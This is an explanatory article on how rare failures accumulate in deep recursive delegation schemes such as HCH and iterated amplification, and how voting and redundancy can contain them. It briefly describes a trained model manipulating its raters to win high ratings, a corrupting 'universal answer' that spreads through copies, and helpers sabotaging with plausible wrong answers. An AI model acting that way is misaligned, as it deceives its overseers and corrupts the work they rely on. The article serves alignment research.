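# How rare failures add up in deep recursive delegation, and how far redundancy can contain them

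## What recursive delegation is and how it can fail

Recursive delegation is a way of answering a question by handing parts of it, or the next stage of it, to other agents, who may do the same in turn. Large organisations already work roughly like this. A minister asks a department for a report, the department asks an office for a chapter, and somebody in the office looks up a number. Theorists in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed much deeper delegation. In some of their proposals, a question passes through thousands or even millions of layers. A layer is one level of the recursion, in which an agent receives a message, works on it and passes something on. The agents may be people, simulated people, or AI systems trained to answer as a person would. No agent has to do anything hard, but a great many of them have to do their small part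 correctly.

### Humans consulting HCH

The best-known model of recursive delegation is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano first described in 2016. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes an imaginary person, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end, which is why the name contains itself.

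Such a machine might never answer anything. Richard_Kennaway, a commenter on the post, pointed out that if the real Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then so does the copy inside it. Another commenter, Vaniver, replied that it depends on how Hugh behaves. If he passes every question on unchanged, the copies keep passing it on forever and none of them does any work. But he could instead answer whatever he can and split the rest. For example, Hugh might think he could prove a mathematical conjecture if he had three lemmas, and ask for each of them separately. The copy who receives the first lemma finds it too hard and asks for three smaller ones. The copy who receives the first of those proves it. Answers then pass back up, and each copy assembles what it needs from the answers below. The process ends as long as every sub-question is in some definite sense smaller than the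 question it came from.

Most versions also give each person a time limit. In *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, Ought, a non-profit that studied this kind of delegation, gave each worker 15 minutes and used the example "What is 351 × 5019?" The worker at the top can ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, and reply 1,761,669. The second helper can split her question again, into 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, the second of which is trivial. Each helper sees only her own question and, like the worker at the top, has 15 minutes and can ask helpers of her own. HCH is the limiting case, with no cap on the number of calls.

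Someone asked Christiano to picture ten levels of people, each with only one day to think and ten questions to ask, which adds up to about 1.1 billion person-days of work. He guessed that this was roughly enough to start with no calculus and arrive at general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The questioner pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus.

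### Training an AI to approximate the tree

Nobody can run HCH, but iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is Christiano's scheme for training an AI to approximate it. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, uses the example of a personal assistant. A person trains a model to do an assistant's tasks as she would do them. The model is no cleverer than she is, but it is fast and she can run many copies. In the amplification step, she gives one copy the meeting schedule, another the lunch order and another the budget, and combines their results into better decisions than she could have made alone. In the distillation step, she trains a new model to produce directly what she and the copies would have produced together. The new model replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

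Each turn of the cycle adds a level. The alignment researcher Beth Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks, the next imitates a person who hands tasks to that first model, and repeating this should lead to a model that imitates an entire large HCH tree. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, noted that the process reaches HCH only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time.

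Alignment theorists wanted recursive delegation because ordinary training needs somebody who can say how well the model is doing, and for some tasks nobody can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. People's snap judgements may be far from the best, and data on how a design turned out take ten years to arrive. The usual solution is to reward the model for something measurable, such as reported satisfaction, but a capable model may then learn to get high ratings by manipulating the people who give them. Delegation might avoid this, because a person who can't judge a whole design can still ask what it would cost, which groups it would serve badly and how often it would break down, and can divide those questions further. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with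 iterated amplification* (2018) makes the same point with network security, where a person who can't oversee the defence of a large network can still say whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

Hubinger also saw reason to hope that the system would be safe. In the limit, he argued, humans do all the thinking in the tree, so the system's power should come from people whose conduct its designers can influence. He acknowledged that those people might still carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

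Christiano and colleagues tried the training method on five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. One problem was to apply a given shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times over, a task that helpers can halve repeatedly until only single shuffles remain. The models learned all five tasks almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but errors arose at both steps of the cycle. The helpers were slightly more accurate at their own level than the amplified team was one level deeper, because the team needed several of their answers to be right at once. Each new model was also a little less accurate than the team it imitated. With at most five halvings, these errors did little harm. A trained model doesn't use the tree of helpers and may find a more direct way to the answer, so one can't work out how often it will fail just by counting the tree's members.

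### Trees and lines

Delegation can take the form of a branching tree or a line. In a tree, which Ought calls recursion, each member puts several questions to several helpers. In a line, which Ought calls iteration, each worker receives the problem and the partial answer so far, improves that answer, and leaves notes for the next worker. HCH and IDA are usually drawn as trees. QACI, Tamsin Leake's proposal to define an AI's goal by what a person would have answered to other questions, can run as a very long line.

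*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes a small-scale test of delegation in a line, run in autumn 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical programming puzzles for ten minutes each, with every player taking over the previous player's notes and code. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent a total of 48 hours on them and solved four. This result is not conclusive evidence against the method, because players were new to the format, many puzzles had only a handful of turns, and nobody ran a proper comparison with people working alone. One player recalled opening a ten-page document and spending the whole ten minutes reading it. The same player did well when a predecessor had left a clear next step that made sense without the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for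 prime numbers.

A line of delegation can go much deeper than a tree. If every member of a tree consults two others, the membership doubles at each level, and by about level 270 the tree has more members than the observable universe has atoms. A line of a million layers needs only a million members, or one person consulted a million times. A failure "millions of layers down" can therefore only happen in a line. Trees have a reliability problem too, but it comes from having a huge number of members spread over a few levels, so a mistake at the bottom passes through only those few levels to reach the top.

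### Four kinds of failure

A participant may never answer, as when you email a question to a colleague who has just gone on leave. Or the answer may arrive garbled, like a voicemail left from a noisy train.

A delegate can also return a wrong answer that looks plausible. For example, a stranger might give you friendly, detailed directions to the station with a left turn where there should be a right, and you couldn't tell from the directions alone that they were wrong.

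The strangest kind is an input that corrupts whoever reads it. A chain letter is a mild example. Some readers fear bad luck if they break the chain, so they copy the letter and send it on, and it spreads without further help from its author. A commenter on Christiano's post, cousin_it, worried about an extreme version, a "universal answer" that brainwashes its reader into returning the same answer. Such a message would satisfy the definition of HCH, since every copy would be answering as Hugh would after reading it. Christiano agreed that the definition can have more than one solution when questions don't reliably shrink, and said that ruling out a bad one would take work.

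Repair depends mostly on whether the next layer can tell that something has gone wrong. A visible failure is one it can recognise, usually including missing and unreadable answers, and it can respond by asking again or asking someone else. A silent failure is a wrong answer that looks acceptable, so the next layer builds on it as if it were correct. The longest chain in the relay experiment, with 41 players, failed because of a silent failure. One line of code set the first digit of a number wrongly, and the bug survived to the last player. Many players had a chance to catch it, but the program was large, and ten minutes was too short to find one bad line.

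A check can turn some silent failures into visible ones. One of the toy problems of Christiano and colleagues is to find the distance between two points in a network. The algorithm asks a helper for the first stop on the shortest route, then tests whether that stop is directly connected to the starting point. If it isn't, the algorithm returns a question mark instead of a number, so whoever asked can see that the answer is missing. But a stop that is directly connected and lies on a longer route passes the test, so that mistake stays silent.

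Ought raised a harder case, in which each member does something sensible with the small piece it sees, but no member sees the whole and the result is still wrong. The fault lies in how the pieces fit together, so checking the members one by one wouldn't find it.

### Independence

The obvious remedy for an unreliable member is to ask several. How well this works depends on whether their failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more or less likely. Suppose two clerks add up the same column of figures, and each gets it wrong one time in a hundred. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong only one time in ten thousand. But if the usual cause is a smudge on a receipt they both use, both may be wrong nearly one time in a hundred. If they also misread the smudge in the same way, they'll get the same wrong total, and anyone comparing their answers may take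 the match as confirmation.

This is a particular problem for HCH because all the helpers are copies of the same person. If Hugh has a false belief about bridges, so does every copy he consults. Perfect copies with identical inputs and no randomness would give identical answers, so consulting a thousand would be no better than consulting one. Copies that get differently worded questions, or that vary a little at random, may do better. A corrupting message is again the worst case, since it can compromise every copy that reads it.

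The per-step failure probability, whose standard symbol is ε, is the chance that one agent, given a correct input, fails to return a correct output. An agent's failure to find a bug it inherited doesn't count toward ε, because the agent hasn't introduced a new error, even though the chain still fails.

Ought observed that the more calls a scheme makes to its workers, the likelier it is that one of them fails, and concluded that reliability has to grow along with capability. Christiano had already proposed a way to do this, called reliability amplification, which combines agents that usually behave well into a group that misbehaves more rarely. HCH is defined using a machine that imitates Hugh perfectly, so the problem doesn't arise in the definition. In any real version, the members' chance of failure, ε, will be above zero, and the question is whether anyone can trust a very deep process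 made of such members.

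## How failure probabilities add up in chains and trees

Suppose ten people each do one step of a job, each gets it wrong one time in a hundred, and the job succeeds only if every step is right. The chance of success is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4%, so the job fails about 9.6% of the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at 69 steps, with the same error rate per step, the job becomes slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

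### Chains

A chain of n steps, each with failure probability ε, gets through without a failure with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − ε)^n.

There is a handier version. The natural logarithm of 1 − ε is slightly below −ε, so (1 − ε)^n is slightly below e^(−nε), where e is about 2.718. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) uses this step to prove that the chance of success shrinks at least exponentially with the number of steps. When ε is small the two are almost equal, and the chance of at least one failure is about

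1 − e^(−nε).

The product nε is the average number of failures per chain, and to a good approximation nothing else matters. A thousand steps that each fail one time in a thousand are as risky as a million steps that each fail one time in a million. For a chain of a million steps, the formula gives:

| ε | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | practically certain |
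| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% |

In the top row, the chance of getting through without a failure is less than 10^-400. A one-in-a-million failure with a million opportunities happens once per chain on average, but some chains have two or three failures and 37% have none, so only 63% have at least one.

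Solving the formula for ε gives the reliability each step needs. If the chain may fail with probability at most δ, then ε can be at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/n), which is roughly δ/n when δ is small. For a million-step chain to fail no more than half the time, each step can fail at most about once in 1.4 million tries. For the chain to fail no more than 1% of the time, each step can fail at most about once in 100 million tries. A chain ten times as long needs steps that fail a tenth as often. Such reliability would also be hard to verify, because a tester would need about 300 million trials in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that ε is below one in 100 million.

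### Trees

A tree with L levels and b helpers per member has (b^L − 1)/(b − 1) members. Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels and ten helpers per member could get from no calculus to general relativity. That tree has 1,111,111,111 members, each of whom works for one day. Elsewhere he imagined that on one day in a million he might feel an urge to destroy things. If that holds for everyone in the tree, about 1,100 members would feel that urge on the day they work. Roughly 1,000 of them would be on the bottom level, 100 on the level above, and 11 across the other eight levels.

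The effect on the final answer depends on whether one bad member can spoil it. If any bad member can, the tree is as fragile as a chain of 1.1 billion steps, and its chance of a good answer is about one in 10^482. Reducing the risk of a bad answer to 1% would require people who have only one bad day in 110 billion, or one every 300 million years.

But a bad answer from the bottom has to get past nine other people to reach the top. Let q be the chance that a helper's bad answer makes the answer one level up bad too. Each member has ten helpers, so the average number of bad members whose influence reaches the top is

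ε × (1 + 10q + (10q)² + … + (10q)⁹).

If q is 1, this is the 1,100 from before. If q is one half, it is 2.4, and the final answer is bad about 88% of the time, assuming each bad answer gets through independently of the others. If q is one tenth, the final answer is bad in about one in 100,000 trees, and if q is one twentieth, in about two in a million trees.

If 10q is above 1, each extra level adds more risk than the level before it, because the number of helpers grows faster than their mistakes die out. If 10q is below 1, each extra level adds less, and the tree's risk stays close to that of a single person however deep the tree grows.

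Nobody has a general value for q, and surely it varies by task. In Ought's multiplication example it is practically 1, because a wrong partial product makes the total wrong. It should be much lower when a helper supplies one of ten considerations for a judgement call. It may also be higher for sabotage, as on Christiano's bad day, than for honest mistakes, because a helper who wants to do harm can choose a wrong answer that looks right.

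### Unneeded steps and uneven steps

The chain formula holds exactly if the result depends on every step, no later step corrects an error, ε is the same at every step, and failures are independent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) proves it under much the same assumptions for chains of AI agents under attack. It also shows that if later agents sometimes repair earlier errors, the formula gives an upper limit on the risk.

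A step that doesn't affect the result shouldn't count towards n. If only 1,000 of a million steps matter and ε is one in a million, the chain fails 0.1% of the time, whereas counting all million steps would give 63%. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), an AI agent completed 72.7% of its 20-part tasks, although multiplying its success rates on the parts predicted about 35%. One possible reason is that some parts didn't affect the graded result, since the grading didn't cover every intermediate result.

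If ε varies from step to step, the sum of the individual values replaces nε. A single weak step can then account for most of the total. If one step in a chain of a million fails 10% of the time and the rest fail once in a billion tries, the chain fails about 10% of the time, and improving the other 999,999 steps would barely help. A chain whose steps become less reliable does worse than you would predict from its early steps. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), for example, the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. If steps instead improve quickly enough, even an endless chain can have a good chance of never failing. For example, if the first step fails 1% of the time, the second a quarter as often, the third a ninth as often and so on, the values add up to no more than about 1.6%, however long the chain.

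### Retries and recovery

Visible failures are easy to handle because the next layer can retry the step. Suppose each attempt at a step fails visibly with probability ε, independently of earlier attempts. A step takes one attempt, and with probability ε it has to start over, so on average a step takes 1/(1 − ε) attempts and a chain of n steps takes n/(1 − ε) calls. Even if one call in ten fails, the chain always finishes, and a million steps take about 1.11 million calls on average.

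The number of retries can be limited. If each call fails 1% of the time and a million-step chain gives up after three failed attempts at the same step, each step has a one-in-a-million chance of being lost, and the chain fails 63% of the time. Allowing a fourth attempt lowers the chain's failure rate to 1%, and a fifth lowers it to 0.01%.

Retrying works only if a new attempt has a fresh chance of success. Repeating an unanswerable question just wastes calls. Retries can also do damage when a step acts on the outside world. Ordinary software recognises a repeated request because it is identical to the original, but Wang and colleagues point out that a language model writes the request anew and may word it differently. They cite systems in which an agent restored to an earlier point can make the same payment twice. Members of an HCH tree only answer questions, so asking them twice does no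 such damage.

Retries don't help with silent failures. Let v be the chance that an attempt fails visibly and s the chance that it fails silently. If each visible failure is retried until an attempt appears to succeed, the accepted answer is wrong with probability s/(1 − v), slightly more than s. With v at 10% and s at one in a million, a million-step chain always delivers an answer, but 67% of the time at least one of its steps has failed silently.

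Silent failures do less harm if later steps can repair them. Suppose that a correct chain goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong one gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, the chain goes wrong as often as it recovers, which happens when the share of time it spends in the wrong state is

ε/(ε + r).

*A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) uses the continuous-time version of this formula for machines that break down and get repaired. If ε is 0.001, an unprotected chain of a million steps is almost certain to fail. If each later step also has a 10% chance of correcting an error, the chain is wrong only about 1% of the time, whether it has a million steps or a billion.

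However, some errors may be beyond repair. Wang and colleagues modeled runs as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If contaminated runs never recover, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive 100 steps, but only about 1% survive 1,000 and practically none survive a million. Recovery produces a steady error rate only if no error is final. Otherwise it just delays failure, and on a very long chain even a small chance of irreversible failure adds up as ε did.

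### Failures that come together

Shared errors usually make a chain without redundancy more reliable, because they concentrate the failures in fewer chains, and further failures do no more harm to a chain that has already failed. Suppose each chain has a million steps, and a step fails once in a million tries on average. If the failures are independent, 63% of chains fail. Now suppose that one chain in ten has a confused operator and fails once in 100,000 steps, while the other nine never fail. The average ε is the same, but only about 10% of chains fail.

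*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) gives a smaller example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time. If the errors are independent, at least one belief is wrong 36% of the time. If the two are always wrong together, this falls to 20%. Shared errors are bad for voting, however, because they raise the chance that both beliefs are wrong from 4% to 20%.

Esary and colleagues proved the general result for "associated" variables. Variables are associated if any two quantities that never fall when one of the variables rises have a covariance of zero or more, meaning the quantities don't tend to move in opposite directions. If the steps of a chain are associated, the chance that they all succeed is at least the product of their separate chances. Huseby and Dahl set out the short proof in *STK3405*, for students at the University of Oslo. Each step scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.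 Because the steps are associated, the first score and the product of all the others have a covariance of at least zero. The chance that every step succeeds is therefore at least the chance that the first does, times the chance that all the others do. Repeating the argument for the remaining steps gives the full product.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) derives the opposite, that positively correlated errors make success fall faster than exponentially, but the derivation is wrong. It starts from the fact that correlation makes the number of failures vary more from run to run. If the average number of failures stays the same, though, more variation usually means more runs with no failures at all. For example, if two beliefs are each wrong 20% of the time, and always at the same time, then both are right 80% of the time, but the paper's formula puts that chance at no more than 57%.

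Still, positive correlation between each pair of steps is a weaker condition than association, and it doesn't guarantee that a chain fails no more often than it would with independent steps. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) constructs two chains of three steps in which every step fails half the time and every pair has the same slight positive correlation. One chain fails 73% of the time and the other 96%, compared with 87.5% if the steps were independent. In the worse chain, failures mostly occur one at a time, so they spoil as many runs as possible.

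However the steps' failures depend on each other, a chain's failure probability is at least that of its worst step and at most the sum of all the steps' failure probabilities, which is nε if they are all equal. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) says these limits are often too wide to use. Four steps that each succeed 75% of the time could form a chain that succeeds anywhere from 0% to 75% of the time. The limits are just as unhelpful for a million steps with ε at one in a million, since they run from one in a million to certainty. But if ε is one in a billion, the worst case is 0.1%, almost exactly what independent failures would give. A designer who can make nε small doesn't need to know how the failures in an unprotected chain depend on each other.

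How one measures ε also matters. Li proved that if each step fails with probability at most ε given that no earlier step has failed, then the chain's risk is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, even if the steps are not independent. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) relies on the same fact. The models it studied made errors 8.9% of the time just after an error and 3.1% of the time otherwise, but the higher rate applies only after an error, so it doesn't affect the chance of a flawless run. Using the average over all steps as ε would mix the two rates and make flawless runs look rarer than they are.

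## How copies and votes can stop errors from accumulating

A chain can become more reliable without better members if several copies do each step and only the majority's answer goes forward. A single bad copy then no longer spoils the result. The mathematician John von Neumann founded the theory of such systems in five lectures in 1952, published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He had both computers and brains in mind.

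### A vote of three

Suppose three copies answer the same yes-or-no question. Each is wrong with probability ε, and their errors are independent. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3ε²(1 − ε), and the chance that all three are wrong is ε³. The majority is therefore wrong with probability

3ε² − 2ε³.

With ε at one in a thousand, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. That's a huge improvement, but a chain of a million steps still suffers three wrong votes on average. If the votes themselves never malfunction, the results are:

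| Copies per step | Chance that a vote is wrong | Chance that a million-step chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 in a million | 95% |
| 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion | 0.0035% |

Each extra pair of copies makes the vote roughly 300 times less likely to be wrong. Voting works even better on questions with many possible answers, because two copies that err independently will often give different wrong answers. If three copies give three different answers, the failure is visible and the chain can run that step again.

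A vote among three copies doesn't help if each copy is right less than half the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) noted this in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, which studied computers for space and military missions, where nobody could make repairs. Voting can even increase errors. If each copy is wrong 60% of the time, for example, the majority is wrong about 65% of the time.

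### How often to vote

A long chain can fail more often than it succeeds even when each step is very reliable. If the failure rate per step, ε, is one in a million, a chain of a million steps finishes without a failure 37% of the time. Someone might run three such chains and take a majority vote only on their final yes-or-no answers. If any failure makes a chain's answer wrong, the majority is right only 31% of the time, which is worse than running one chain.

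Lyons and Vanderkulk considered a computer with the same 37% chance of surviving its mission. They calculated that splitting it into 60 modules, building each in triplicate and voting after each one would raise that chance to 95%. If the voting never fails, splitting the work into more modules always improves reliability. Voting after each of the chain's million steps would reduce its chance of failing to about three in a million.

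Real voters can also fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk's design gives each of the three copies its own voter, and the next round of voting can outvote a single bad one. Suppose a voter fails once in a thousand tries. By their formula, the computer does best with about 1,000 rounds of voting, which give it a 98.8% chance of survival. With a million rounds, it fails 95% of the time, compared with 63% for a computer with no redundancy. As the number of rounds grows without limit, its reliability falls to zero. Leaving aside the cost of the extra copies, it is best to space the votes so that a voter fails about as often as the stretch of work before it.

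### When every part is unreliable

Von Neumann assumed from the start that every component fails, including the ones that count the votes. His simplest example is a memory that holds one bit, a yes or a no, by passing it around a loop. On each pass the bit flips with probability ε. After s passes the chance that it is right is

½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s.

If ε is one in a thousand, the bit is right 57% of the time after 1,000 passes and about 50% of the time after 10,000, which is no better than chance. More generally, information stored anywhere during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it (Gács, 1986).

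Von Neumann's remedy was to feed the same information to three identical machines and let one more component take the majority of their outputs. Let η be the chance that each of the three outputs is wrong. The true majority is then wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The component that counts the votes reports the opposite of the true majority with probability ε. Its report is wrong if the majority is wrong and it counts correctly, or if the majority is right and it miscounts. The new chance of error is

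η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

The output can go into another vote of three, and so on for as many layers as one likes. Take ε = 0.01 and start with perfect inputs. The error is 1% after one layer, 1.029% after two and 1.031% after three, and then it barely moves. If the inputs start out wrong 30% of the time, the error falls to 22%, 13%, 5.7%, 1.9% and 1.1% over the next five layers and settles at the same level. Setting η′ equal to η gives that level exactly:

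η = ½(1 − √((1 − 6ε)/(1 − 2ε))).

For ε = 0.01 this is 1.03%. A single final component is at most 1 − ε reliable, so the last vote alone accounts for 1 percentage point of the error. All the layers below it add only 0.03 points, however many there are.

| ε | Level at which the error settles |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1003% |
| 1% | 1.03% |
| 5% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 15% | 31% |
| 16% | 38% |
| 1 in 6 or more | 50% |

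At ε = 1/6 the method collapses. To see why, suppose the inputs are nearly worthless, so that each is wrong with probability ½ − d for some small edge d. Putting this into the formula gives a new edge of

(1 − 2ε)(1.5d − 2d³).

When d is small, the d³ term hardly matters, so the vote multiplies the edge by about 1.5. Noise in the voting component then multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The edge grows only if 1.5(1 − 2ε) is above 1, so ε must be below 1/6. At or above 1/6, every layer shrinks the edge, and a deep enough tree of votes retains almost none of the original information.

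Hajek and Weller (1991), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, used the same recursion and proved that no rule can do better than majority voting, at least for components with three inputs arranged in a tree. Such trees can compute every yes-or-no function with an error that stays below one half by a fixed margin if ε is below 1/6, but not if it is 1/6 or more. A component that errs with probability ε is equivalent to one that replaces its output with a coin flip with probability 2ε, so the threshold corresponds to replacing a third of all outputs with coin flips.

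Hajek and Weller's construction needs components that fail with probability exactly ε, which they called "reliably unreliable". If ε is only an upper limit, the known constructions work up to about 8.4%, and the true threshold is between that and 1/6. They also left open what happens when one component's output feeds several others. For such circuits, *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) proves a looser limit that Evans and Schulman found in 1999. With k inputs per component, reliable computation is impossible once ε exceeds ½ − 1/(2√k), or 21.1% for three inputs.

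### Fresh copies at every vote

The recursion gives a final error of 1.03% for a chain of a million layers only if the errors in the three inputs to each vote are independent. Von Neumann ensured this by giving every vote three sub-trees of its own, which share no components. Each vote in those sub-trees needs three fresh sub-trees in turn, so the number of components triples with every layer.

He called this impractical. He estimated that a machine with 160 layers would need more components than the universe has electrons. At a million layers, the number of components would have 477,122 digits. The 1.03% result can apply to a shallow tree of delegates, but not to a line a million layers deep.

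Von Neumann's proof for machines that do more than vote also needs much better components. A working step combines different pieces of information, any of which may be wrong, so in the worst case it turns an error of η into ε + 3η. Voting must bring the error back down before the next working step. He could guarantee this only for ε below 0.73%, and an overall error of 2% required an ε of 0.41%.

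### Layers of fixed width

A long line can afford only a limited number of members per layer, each of whom reads answers from the layer before. Suppose every member asks everyone in the previous layer, takes the majority answer and then passes on the wrong answer 1% of the time. As long as the previous majority was right, the new members err independently. But if a majority of them ever errs in the same layer, the next layer takes the wrong answer as its starting point and preserves it just as faithfully as it would have preserved the right one. How long that takes depends on the width:

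| Members per layer | Average number of layers until the majority goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3,400 |
| 5 | 100,000 |
| 7 | 2.9 million |
| 9 | 82 million |
| 11 | 2.3 billion |

With nine members per layer, a million-layer line succeeds about 99% of the time. Each extra pair of members makes the line last nearly 30 times longer, so the width it needs grows only logarithmically with depth, but a line of any fixed width still fails eventually.

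Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, proved theorems of this kind for members who read much less. In their main model, the first layer receives a single bit, and each later member takes the majority of three randomly chosen members of the previous layer. The members make no mistakes, but every message between them flips with probability δ. If δ is below 1/6 and the width is at least a certain multiple of the logarithm of the depth, the majority of a layer matches the original bit more often than a coin flip would, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero with depth. This guarantee is weaker than near-certainty, since the bit may already be lost in the first few layers. If δ is above 1/6, the bit is eventually lost even in much wider layers.

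Each member can tolerate more noise if it reads more inputs. Under Makur and colleagues' formula for majority votes, the noise threshold rises from 16.7% with three inputs to 23.3% with five and 27.1% with seven, and it approaches 50% as the number of inputs grows.

They also proved that a layer of fixed width eventually loses the bit under any rule, for any δ above zero. Flipping a message with probability δ has the same effect as replacing it, with probability 2δ, by the result of a fair coin flip. A layer of w members who each read three messages receives 3w messages, and coin flips replace all of them at once with probability (2δ)^(3w). When that happens, nothing in the layer depends on the original bit, so no later member can recover it. Because the width is fixed, this probability is the same in every layer, so the bit is eventually lost.

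Widening the layers slowly doesn't prevent a complete wipe-out either. If the width at layer k is at most log k / (3 log(1/(2δ))), the chance of a wipe-out at that layer is at least 1/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit, so a wipe-out is still certain eventually. It may take an extremely long time, and in practice an ordinary wrong majority would occur much sooner.

If every member reads the whole previous layer, the width needs to grow only like the square root of the logarithm of the depth. A layer of w members then receives w² separate messages, and noise has to spoil many of them to cause a failure. This saving requires the noise to be in the messages. If the members themselves err, as AI agents do, all w of them can err at once however much they have read, so the width must again grow like the logarithm of the depth.

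### Bundles that compute

Remembering one bit is the easiest task a chain can have. For machines that also compute, von Neumann proposed carrying every message on a bundle of N parallel lines. The message is a yes if at least 93% of the lines are active and a no if at most 7% are. Anything in between is a malfunction. A restoring step follows each working step. It shuffles the lines and combines them in small groups, which pushes a nearly unanimous bundle closer to unanimity.

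The shuffle is essential. Without it, the same few lines would keep being combined with each other, and an error in one group would keep returning to that group. The machine would then be a collection of small, separate machines, each as fragile as it would be alone.

Von Neumann estimated how often a bundle malfunctions when its components have an ε of 0.5%. About 3% of operations go wrong with 1,000 lines, around five in a million with 5,000, and two or three in ten billion with 10,000. At the same ε, keeping the risk of failure to 1% takes bundles of about 8,000 lines for a million-step computation and about 12,000 for a billion steps. If ε is above 1.07%, no bundle is thick enough. The bundles are so thick partly because each of his components reads only two lines. Each copy reduces errors much more when an agent can read a whole layer.

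He also considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds. To keep it to one error in eight hours, it would need bundles of 14,000 lines. Adding 25% more lines to each bundle would cut the error rate by a factor of 1,600.

From these numbers, von Neumann surmised that the thickness has to grow only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Some computations need at least a logarithmic factor of redundancy. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991) proved this for networks of noisy components that compute whether the number of ones in their input is odd or even. Dobrushin and Ortyukov had stated the result in 1977, but Pippenger and colleagues replaced part of their analysis, which they thought was mistaken.

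### Agents that drop out but do not lie

In all these models, a faulty component gives the wrong answer. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses a milder fault, in which answers can go missing but are never wrong. Its model splits a task into many true-or-false claims, each with an agent that either reports the correct verdict or abstains. Verifiers test small groups of claims together, but they may time out, and messages between agents and verifiers may get lost.

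Their example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. The first two steps write the numbers as 2k and 2j. The third wrongly gives their sum as 2(k + j + 1), and the fourth concludes that the sum is even. The agents for steps one and two report that those steps are valid, but the other two agents abstain. One verifier tests steps one and four together and passes them, so step four is valid. Another tests the first three steps together and fails them. Since steps one and two are known to be valid, the mistake must be in step three. A third verifier times out, but its result isn't needed.

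A passing test confirms every step it covers, but a failing test shows which step is wrong only if all the others are already known to be valid. If the agent for step two had also abstained, the failing test couldn't have shown whether step two or step three was wrong, and both would have stayed unresolved.

The arithmetic is clearest when the verifiers report whether the number of true claims in their group is odd or even. A verifier can then fill in a missing claim whenever it knows all the others. Suppose each claim belongs to three groups and each group has six claims, agents drop out with probability ε, and the verifiers and messages are reliable. Let p be the chance that a claim is still missing when a verifier asks for it. After another round it is still missing if its own agent dropped out and neither of the claim's two other verifiers could fill it in:

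p′ = ε(1 − (1 − p)⁵)².

Engineers use the same recursion for codes that restore lost data. In a large network with ε below about 43%, p shrinks to zero and nearly every claim gets a verdict. When ε is 45%, the process stops making progress with about 32% of the claims still open. Ordinary pass-or-fail tests are less helpful, and generally leave some claims open however many rounds the agents run.

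Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik also proved that no single noise level can represent all three kinds of dropout. Extra agents don't make up for a broken verifier, and neither extra agents nor a working verifier can fix a message format that the recipient can't read. To improve such a network, one therefore has to find out which of the three is limiting it.

Missing answers are easier to repair than wrong ones because a single surviving answer is enough. Three copies that drop out independently are all missing with probability ε³, whereas a vote of three is wrong with probability about 3ε². With ε at one in a thousand, a million-step chain with three copies per step fails 0.1% of the time if the copies only drop out, and 95% of the time if they give wrong answers. Using enough copies helps even if each drops out 90% of the time, but no number of copies helps if each is wrong half the time on yes-or-no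 questions. If all the copies of a step drop out, the next layer can request the step again.

Extra rounds of communication are also safe in the dropout model, because they can replace a missing verdict with a correct one but never change a correct verdict. If agents can be wrong, another round may spread an error to members who had the right answer. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik excluded this case from their theory, along with dropouts that share a cause. Their example was faulty code that passes every test in a fixed set.

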